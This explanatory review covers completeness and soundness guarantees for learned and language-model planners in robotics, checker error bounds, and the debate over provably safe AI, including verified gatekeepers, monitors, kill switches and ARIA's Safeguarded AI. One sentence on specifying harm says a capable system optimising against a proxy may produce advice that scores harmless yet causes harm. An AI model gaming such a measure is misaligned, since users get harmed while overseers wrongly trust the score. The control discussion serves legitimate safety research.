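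### Learned samples in RRT

In *Learning Sampling Distributions for Robot Motion Planning*, Ichter, Harrison and Pavone (2017) trained a generative model on successful motion plans. Given a new start, goal and map, the model produces configurations likely to lie near a good path. The planner draws some of its samples from the model and the rest uniformly from the whole space.

The uniform samples preserve completeness. In the RRT proof by Kleinbort and colleagues, a sample that lands in the next ball of the chain joins the tree regardless of the tree's other vertices, so badly placed learned samples can't prevent it from joining. If each sample is uniform with probability s, its chance of landing in the next ball is at least s times the chance under uniform sampling alone.

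In the earlier example, a path of length 1 in a unit square, RRT needed at most about 40,000 samples on average. With s = 0.1, the bound is about 400,000, and it holds even if the model is useless. The probability of failure still falls exponentially with the number of samples, and a good model can lead to a path with far fewer samples than the bound.

In one simulation by Ichter and colleagues, a spacecraft with two arms and 12 state variables had to fly through an asteroid field. When the model supplied half of the samples, the path's cost was within a few percent of the optimum almost immediately. With only uniform samples, the cost was still more than 60% above the optimum after 10,000 samples. But when the model supplied 75% or more, the planner kept failing on a few problems because the model's samples missed an important region.

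*Convex-Neural RRT* (2026) describes a planner that takes all its samples from the corner points of obstacles and uses a network to choose which corners to favour. It draws no samples uniformly from the whole space, so the argument above doesn't cover it.

### How much time learned guidance saves

*Conformalized Non-uniform Sampling Strategies for Accelerated Sampling-based Motion Planning* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2025) starts from a rough path that may be impossible to follow. It uses conformal prediction on 50 solved problems to find a margin around such paths that should contain a near-optimal path 90% of the time. The planner then draws half of its samples from inside the margin and half from the whole free space.

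Guiding RRT* with a rough path from A* on a coarse grid cut the time it needed to find a first path by 24% to 86%, depending on the robot and the amount of clutter. Google's Gemini Pro, given a picture and a description of the map, worked about as well as A* for supplying the rough path. However, those times leave out the 6.7 seconds Gemini took on average to produce its path, compared with 0.3 seconds for A*.

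The 90% figure no longer applies in mazes unlike the calibration problems, and the savings there shrank to 24% for a simple car and 15% for a car with five state variables. A sampler like the one from 2017, trained on open scenes with scattered obstacles, saved only 4% and 3% in the same mazes.

*Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees* (Hassidof, Jurgenson and Solovey, 2025) presents DiTree, a planner for robots with dynamics that replaces RRT's random choice of actions with a generative model that takes nearby obstacles into account. DiTree still simulates every action and discards any branch that collides. The paper proves that DiTree is probabilistically complete if the model has full support, meaning it gives every region of the action space a positive probability. That probability can be tiny, so the theorem does not rule out a very slow search.

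Full support also isn't guaranteed. For speed, the experiments used a flow-matching model with a single denoising step. As in the pillar example, a perfectly trained one-step model would output the average demonstrated action regardless of the noise. Mixing in a fixed share of uniformly random actions would guarantee full support.

Hassidof and colleagues trained the model in one maze and tested DiTree on 15 other maps, with a limit of two minutes per run.

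| Method | Success with a simulated car | Average time of successful car runs | Success with a simulated four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRT | 45% | 67 seconds | 0% |
| SST, another classical planner | 47% | 66 seconds | 0% |
| The learned policy without a tree | 46% | 21 seconds | 7% |
| DiTree | 73% | 23 seconds | 36% |

On one map, a corridor, DiTree got the car to the goal in only 10% of runs, while the other three methods always succeeded. Most of DiTree's branches ended where the car could no longer reach the goal without a collision. Probabilistic completeness doesn't rule out such a low success rate after two minutes.

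In *Optimizing H-Graph Hybridization for Diffusion-Guided RRT*, Talmi (2026) ran DiTree on the four-legged robot in 15 mazes. With the default settings, DiTree reached the goal in 11 of 44 attempts. Talmi then varied the random seed and one setting, and joined the successful paths for each maze into a graph, using a local planner to check every new link. In the 11 mazes where this was possible, the best path through the graph was on average 10% shorter than the best single path.

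### Learned guidance in graph search

A learned heuristic can overestimate the remaining cost, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find a lowest-cost path. Capping the learned estimate at W times that of a heuristic that never overestimates restores the weaker guarantee of weighted A*, that the path found costs at most W times the minimum.

Focal search gives the learned model more freedom. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) explains the method, which repeats three steps:

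1. Compute f = g + h for every open node, using an ordinary heuristic h that never overestimates. Call the lowest value f_min.
2. Make a shortlist of the open nodes whose f is at most w·f_min, where w is the cost ratio that the user will accept.
3. Take the shortlisted node that a guide ranks best. If it is the goal, stop. Otherwise, expand it.

The guide can be any function, including a neural network, because the proof of the cost bound doesn't use its ranking. As in the A* proof, f_min never exceeds the optimal cost. The search can return the goal only from the shortlist, where f is at most w times f_min, so the path costs at most w times the optimum.

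On the small road map from the A* example, the route through A costs 10 and the route through B costs 8. Suppose the guide wrongly ranks B last. After the search has expanded the start and A, the open nodes are B, with f = 8, and the goal, with f = 10. With w = 1.5, the shortlist includes nodes with f up to 12, so the search follows the guide to the goal and returns the route that costs 10. With w = 1.2, the limit is 9.6, so the search has to expand B despite the guide and finds the route that costs 8.

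A bad guide can still waste time. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) points out that f_min may stay the same for many steps, which keeps useful nodes off the shortlist. With a fixed probability, its algorithm ignores the guide and expands the node with the lowest f, much as RRT can reserve a share of its samples for uniform sampling. This helped less on problems where ordinary focal search already made steady progress.

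*RPT* (2026) also uses focal search, to plan the path of a robot looking for a target, guided by a simple count of the places left to visit. The path's expected cost is at most 1 + ε times the optimum, for an ε that the user chooses.

### Translating a task for a complete planner

A language model can work with a planner by translating the task into a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the changes the action makes.

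In its basic form, PDDL describes a finite number of possible situations. Given enough time and memory, a planner that searches them systematically therefore either finds a plan or proves that none exists. LLM+P (2023) and *PDDLCoder* (2026) both use this design.

CEA-List's *Hybrid AI for safe, high-performance robotic planning* describes a planning system for robots. One model describes the scene from an image, and another interprets the user's goal. The system adds safety rules and passes all three to a PDDL planner. If the planner finds that the goal is impossible, the user can correct it. CEA-List, a French research institute, tested the system on a simulator and a robot arm. It reports that the system reached its goals on both, but gives no success rates.

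The planner's guarantee applies to the PDDL description, which may be wrong. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a locked storeroom, and the key is in the office. If the translation leaves out the lock, the planner returns a plan in which the robot goes straight to the storeroom and walks in. The plan is valid for the description, but the real robot gets stuck at the door. If the translation includes the lock but leaves out the key, the planner reports that no plan exists, although one does. So if the translation is wrong, both soundness and completeness can fail for the real task.

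*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a planner can run the translated description. This test catches many errors, but a planner would run both faulty storeroom descriptions without reporting an error.

How much the planner helps depends on the language model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a translation system on four kinds of problem from PlanBench, a standard set of planning tasks. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem of three kinds and more than 90% of the fourth kind, while GPT-5.4 alone did much worse. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, the system raised the average share of problems solved from 77% to 92%. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the planner.

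### Generating plans for a validator

Alternatively, the language model can write the plan itself and leave the checking to a validator. Starting from the initial situation, the validator takes each action in turn, checks its preconditions and applies its effects, then checks whether the goal holds at the end. This is far easier than finding a plan, since the work grows only with the plan's length. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a framework of this kind that sends any problems the checkers find back to the model so it can revise the plan.

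A sound validator makes the system sound, because it rejects every invalid plan. It doesn't make the system complete, because the model may never propose a valid plan, and a thousand rejections don't prove that none exists. The validator also needs a correct description of the task. If a language model translated the storeroom task and left out the lock, the validator would accept the plan that fails at the locked door.

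*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested this design on 360 new tasks of eight kinds. The models received correct PDDL descriptions and couldn't use other software, and the sound validator VAL checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4, solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner solved 234 within 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. GPT-5 solved 205, and one of its valid plans had 1,729 steps.

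Progress has been fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the task descriptions with random strings, GPT-4.1 solved none, GPT-5 solved 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231. Familiarity may explain part of Gemini's score, because it identified four of the eight kinds of task from their structure. But on the other four kinds, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names.

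Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best classical planner had different strengths. Gemini solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, and the planner solved 23. On planetary rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 and the planner solved 31. Together they would have solved at least 279 tasks, which is the total when the better result is taken for each kind of task. Running a complete planner alongside the language model also restores completeness.

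Classical planners typically solve these tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need clusters of graphics processors. Classical planners are also still much better at finding the shortest plan. A validator can't easily help the language models with this, since proving that a plan is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one.

### When the checker makes mistakes

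Many robot tasks have no exact validator. *Flow Motion Policy* (2026) generates several paths for a robot arm and carries out the first one a collision checker accepts. Such a checker can miss a thin wall, a simulator can get friction wrong, and a learned model that evaluates camera images can fail to detect an object.

Soh and Lim analyse a planner that makes up to q attempts and returns the first plan that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects all of them, the planner returns nothing. Let ε be the highest probability that the checker accepts an invalid plan. Each attempt then adds at most ε to the risk, so

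probability of returning an invalid plan ≤ q·ε

With a false-acceptance rate of 1% and a tolerance of 5% for invalid plans, this simple certificate covers only five attempts, which may be too few to find a valid plan. For the earlier task of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, about 37% of proposals are valid. Even if the checker accepts every valid plan, there is a 10% chance that none of the five proposals is valid.

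The certificate is cautious because a planner that often proposes valid plans will usually stop early. With a checker that accepts 1% of invalid plans, a planner can retry without limit and still return an invalid plan at most 5% of the time, provided at least 16% of its proposals are valid. But if only one proposal in a thousand is valid, the checker will accept about ten invalid plans for every valid one, and a planner that retries until the checker accepts something will return an invalid plan 91% of the time.

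### Why feedback matters more than retries

Valid proposals become extremely rare on long tasks. The table assumes that each step succeeds 99% of the time and that the checker makes no mistakes. The last two columns give the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of finding a valid plan.

| Steps in the task | Share of first proposals that are valid | Attempts if proposals never improve | Attempts if feedback doubles the valid share each time |
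|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 7 | 3 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 455 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 69,000 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 1.6 billion | 30 |

Without improvement, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the task. For 1,000 steps, the simple certificate would require a false-acceptance rate below one in a million to keep the risk under 5%. With doubling, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the task's length, and a rate of 0.3% is enough for the same task. Soh and Lim also prove that the number still grows exponentially under slower improvement, where the valid share grows only in proportion to the number of attempts so far or to any fixed power of it.

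Feedback can double the share of proposed plans that are valid when it rules out many invalid plans at once. Suppose the robot's plan fails because the storeroom is locked. If the checker only rejects that plan, the model may propose thousands of others that begin by going through the same door. If the checker also reports that the door is locked, the model can avoid all of them. As long as valid plans are rare, removing half of the invalid proposals and none of the valid ones roughly doubles the valid share.

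Checking a plan in stages has a similar effect. If a 1,000-step task is split into ten stages of 100 steps, each stage has a 37% chance of being valid. When the planner settles each stage before going on to the next, allowing up to 12 attempts per stage gives a 96% chance of completing the plan. The planner then needs at most 120 attempts instead of 69,000, and each attempt covers only a tenth of the task. The check at the end of a stage must also confirm that the goal is still reachable, or the planner may settle on a stage that leads to a dead end.

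The checker's mistakes still add up, even if it wrongly accepts only 1% of invalid stages. The planner generates about 17 invalid stages on average while building a plan, so the risk of accepting at least one could be as high as 17%.

Feedback can also make a checker's mistakes more frequent. Soh and Lim's bound assumes that the limit ε holds for every invalid plan, whatever happened earlier in the search. A checker that always gives the same answer for the same plan can meet a 1% limit of this kind only if it never accepts an invalid plan. An average false-acceptance rate of 1% is enough for the five-attempt calculation if the proposals come independently from a fixed distribution, but feedback changes the distribution. For example, if a glass door is missing from the robot's map, the checker will always accept the route through the glass, and the model becomes more likely to propose that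 route as the checker rejects routes that cross mapped walls.

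## Can verification be added to generative systems after training?

With safety filters, tracking controllers and plan validators, developers leave the generative model unchanged and prove something about the parts around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers could do the same for many kinds of AI systems, including ones that drive cars, translate code or screen DNA orders.

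"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes a system with three components besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the outputs meet the specification, or a bound on the probability that they don't, which holds if the world model is right. The AI's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them, so the developer doesn't need to know how the AI works inside.

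Nath and colleagues' certificates for quadcopter plans fit this description. The plant's equations are the world model, the obstacles and goal region are the specification, and the program that computes the boxes is the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. Several methods from earlier sections have a place on these scales:

| Component | Lower on the scale | Higher on the scale |
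|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect, such as a video-generating model | Equations that engineers wrote for a known environment |
| Specification | Rules in plain language that an AI interprets, as in LEASH | Hand-written formal limits, such as a maximum speed |
| Verifier | Tests under randomly varied conditions | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |

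In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further, arguing that proof is the only guaranteed way to control AI that surpasses people, because no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a proof of compliance. They also expect that deployed programs will generally not be neural networks. Instead, an AI would discover an algorithm, and other software would turn it into ordinary code that a verifier can handle. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a program extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. This approach replaces the trained model with verified code, which is much harder to do for a vision-language-action model (VLA) with billions of parameters.

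The case for adding verification after training depends on someone being able to state the property formally, model the world faithfully, compute the proof, and monitor whether the proof's assumptions hold during use.

### Stating the property

For the small plant, "stay within 0.4 of zero" is a complete specification. Control engineers write such limits routinely, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but a capable system that optimises against that measure may find advice that scores as harmless and still causes harm.

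A deeper problem is that a system can cause harm outside whatever its specification describes. A comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives an example from software, where the environment is in principle known exactly. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to specify that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests, the programmer would need to know how every other system can fail. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical.

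Defenders reply that narrow properties are still worth proving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a remote kill switch. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. For example, an engineer can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian even though nobody can define correct pedestrian detection for every image.

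The two sides sometimes argue about different properties. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies. A reader replied that the proposal was only to block particular pathogens. The proposals include both versions. Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to refuse anything not provably safe for humans, and one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples bounds the risk of any given sequence. Blocking particular pathogens takes little more than comparing a sequence with a list, but the proof doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on it.

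### Modelling the world

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and engineers can only approximate the physical world with symbols. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, was free of certain internal faults. The proof didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson estimates that about 50% of Mars missions have failed and that programming accounts for about 20% of that risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

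Living things are far harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would still have to measure the starting state. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so guaranteeing a 99% chance of a safe hour requires ε to be below about three in ten million. Someone still has to justify that number, and Dickson would point out that such figures usually come from past results.

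The model can also represent a person as a set of possible movements, without predicting which one will happen, and the proof must then cover every movement in the set. Tube MPC treats disturbances this way. This approach works well if the set is small, but a robot that must allow for anything a person might do may have no safe action except to stand still.

They also reply that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing for robots, because feedback lets a machine act reliably without an accurate model. π0.7, for example, folded shirts on an unfamiliar robot without being given an equation for cloth.

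In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter doubts that anyone could predict the details of how water freezes from that theory alone, and says that engineers fill the gaps with measurements. But a roboticist rarely needs fundamental physics. Proving that an arm stops in time requires only an upper bound on its stopping distance, which an engineer can get by measuring the distance and adding a margin. A comparable bound for how a pile of wet plates will slide is much harder to find.

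Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model leaves developers with the problem of showing that it matches reality, and that they could put that effort into studying the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage when an engineer can measure the assumption, as with the coefficient of 2 in the small plant.

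### Computing the proof

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of even a fairly small language model are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The evidence on closed-loop verification supports this, since tools there still handle controllers of only a few hundred neurons.

A developer can verify each output without changing the model's weights. Omohundro suggests that an untrusted AI could supply an action or a design together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker would take a few hundred lines of code. If the checker is correct, it will reject any invalid proof, even one from a very capable AI.

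Proofs about code may also become much easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro note that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took people enormous effort, and they expect AI to do such work quickly and at scale. They cite early progress in mathematics, where an OpenAI model proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath collection in 2020 and a system from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022.

For a robot, machine-checked proofs that are easy to produce would be most useful for the code around the generative model, such as the safety filter, the plan validator and the collision checker. Machine checking could also catch mistakes in the theory. The published completeness proof for one version of RRT and the optimality proof for RRT* both contained errors that went uncorrected for years, and a proof checker would have rejected the faulty steps.

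Such proofs wouldn't correct a wrong model of the plant, though. Suppose an AI proves that the code for the small plant's safety filter enforces the barrier condition whenever the motor can deliver the required action. If the plant's true coefficient is 3 instead of the model's 2, the proof about the code is still correct, but the state can leave the safe set.

AI-written proofs also help less with verifying the generative model itself. A policy that may pass a pillar on either side can hit it, and no prover can prove otherwise. Other properties of large networks are hard to prove mainly because the bounds are loose and there are too many cases, and extra labour doesn't remove these obstacles.

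Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this by replacing the network with verified code. Hatfield-Dodds expects such code to be uncompetitive at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using networks for those tasks and still have to deal with the risks.

AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates disagree. A person still has to decide which candidate is right, because a proof checker would accept a valid proof about the storeroom task even if the task description left out the locked door. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving theorems but much less with modelling and specification.

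### Monitoring the assumptions

Because the world model may sometimes be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs of this and handing control to a trustworthy backup when they appear. The backup should have a more limited specification and rely on weaker assumptions. A self-driving car might normally have to obey every traffic rule, for example, while its backup only has to stop without hitting anything. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

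A monitor can only check what it can measure, and it detects some violations too late, as when no sensor picks up a glass door. The backup can also fail. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes a power cut that disabled traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company's remote operators appear to have been overwhelmed. Stopping may be a reasonable response for one car, but many cars stopping at once can block a city's streets, and a certificate for a single car wouldn't cover this.

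Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A DNA synthesiser might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that checks proofs before it acts, and Dalrymple and colleagues add sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Such hardware would itself need a trustworthy manufacturer and some inspection.

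These objections are weaker for a robot that monitors a few physical quantities. The robot can compare its measured speed with a limit many times per second, and its owner can test the brakes.

### Relying on operating evidence and layers

Some people doubt that robots need a proof and would rely instead on testing, experience in use and several imperfect safeguards. Hatfield-Dodds, for instance, wants formal verification to be only one part of a portfolio.

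The required reliability is high. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with a 99% success rate makes 100 mistakes a day. To average at most one mistake a year, it could fail no more than once in 3.65 million movements. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 11 million movements without a failure, or three years for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect that evidence in just over a day.

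This argument for operating evidence is strong, but it has limits. The evidence applies to later robots only if they work in the same conditions as the fleet, and each new version of the model needs fresh evidence. If a mistake can injure someone, collecting the evidence also puts people near the robots at risk. Carchidi cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who makes this complaint about self-driving cars on public roads.

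Dalrymple and colleagues add that experience can go out of date even if the machine doesn't change. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around a car after it has driven a million miles safely. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a million safe miles would suggest a failure rate below one per million miles. That is only weak evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

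The failure rates of separate layers of protection multiply only if the layers fail independently. If a camera, a radar and a laser sensor each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if heavy snow blinds all three at once, the combination may be hardly better than one sensor.

Carchidi argues against accepting errors in safety-critical uses, and cites doubts in a National Academies report that statistical learning alone can raise reliability from 95% to 99.99999999%. Carchidi proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on research into neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

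Carchidi's "performance guarantee" is weaker than a theorem. It requires accurate outputs, identical outputs for identical inputs, and enough reliability to work without regular supervision. Consistency alone adds little safety, because a diffusion policy that always starts from the same noise can be consistent and still hit the same obstacle every time.

Some of Carchidi's evidence is also out of date. In a 2024 test he cites, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 24% of long block-stacking problems and a classical planner solved them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more tasks than the best classical planner in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. The planner still has an advantage because its plans are valid by construction, while the language model's need a validator.

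Theory has helped other industries even without formal proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson, however, argues that structural engineering models give estimates with safety margins, not guarantees. The two points are compatible, and Dickson expects verified onboard models to make cars and drones safer too.

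### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

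Both parts of the plan have changed. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs, because general models had improved faster than expected. Nora Ammann took over as director from Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 account of the new plan, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

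According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. In a new call, open until July 2026, it asked teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. Existing projects on physical systems continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with industrial partners. This work lays the groundwork for a system with formal guarantees, but ARIA doesn't report one in operation.

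ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change isn't evidence that verifying physical systems is impossible. But the programme has moved to the field where the first two premises are easiest to meet, because a program's code is already a formal object and a requirement like "nobody can log in without a valid password" is easy to specify. Ammann points to an earlier US programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. That result concerns hacking and doesn't show that the helicopter can't crash.

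Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases before they approve a specification.

### Safety standards and certified hardware

Industrial robots already come with quantified assurances, but these cover particular safety functions, not the robot's choice of actions. The main international standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its 2011 edition required by default that functions such as the emergency stop average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Testing one robot for three million hours without a failure would take about 340 years, so engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of components, and use designs in which no single fault disables the function.

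A common safety function stops a robot before an approaching person can reach it. The usual calculation assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a robot arm moves towards someone at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. In that half second, the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers 0.3 metres. The safety function therefore has to trigger the stop when the person is 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for measurement errors.

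This small calculation meets all four premises reasonably well. The property is a distance, the model needs only two speeds and a stopping time, the proof is simple arithmetic, and sensors can monitor the arm's speed. There is also no need to define what a person looks like, because a laser scanner can trigger a stop for anything that enters the zone. The robot can run any VLA without affecting the result, as long as the VLA can't override the stop.

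But the assurance is narrow. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that half second and can reach the arm before it stops. The calculation also doesn't cover hot oil that spills from a pan when the robot brakes. Cutting power to a two-legged robot may make it fall on someone, so its safety function must also keep it balanced.

Nvidia's Halos for Robotics, launched in June 2026, applies this kind of assurance to robots that run AI models. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) describes a package of computing hardware, sensor connections and an operating system that supports safety functions. An inspection lab helps companies prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. The first user is Agility Robotics, whose humanoid robots work in factories and warehouses for customers including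 Amazon and Toyota.

Certified hardware and software can make it very likely that a stop command arrives on time, but they can't ensure that a model issues the command when it should or picks up the right box. Halos also includes applications that use external cameras to extend a robot's perception and AI agents to adjust its behaviour. If a safety function depends on one of those agents recognising a person, its reliability depends on the agent's error rate as well as the hardware's, and the developer has to estimate the agent's rate by testing.
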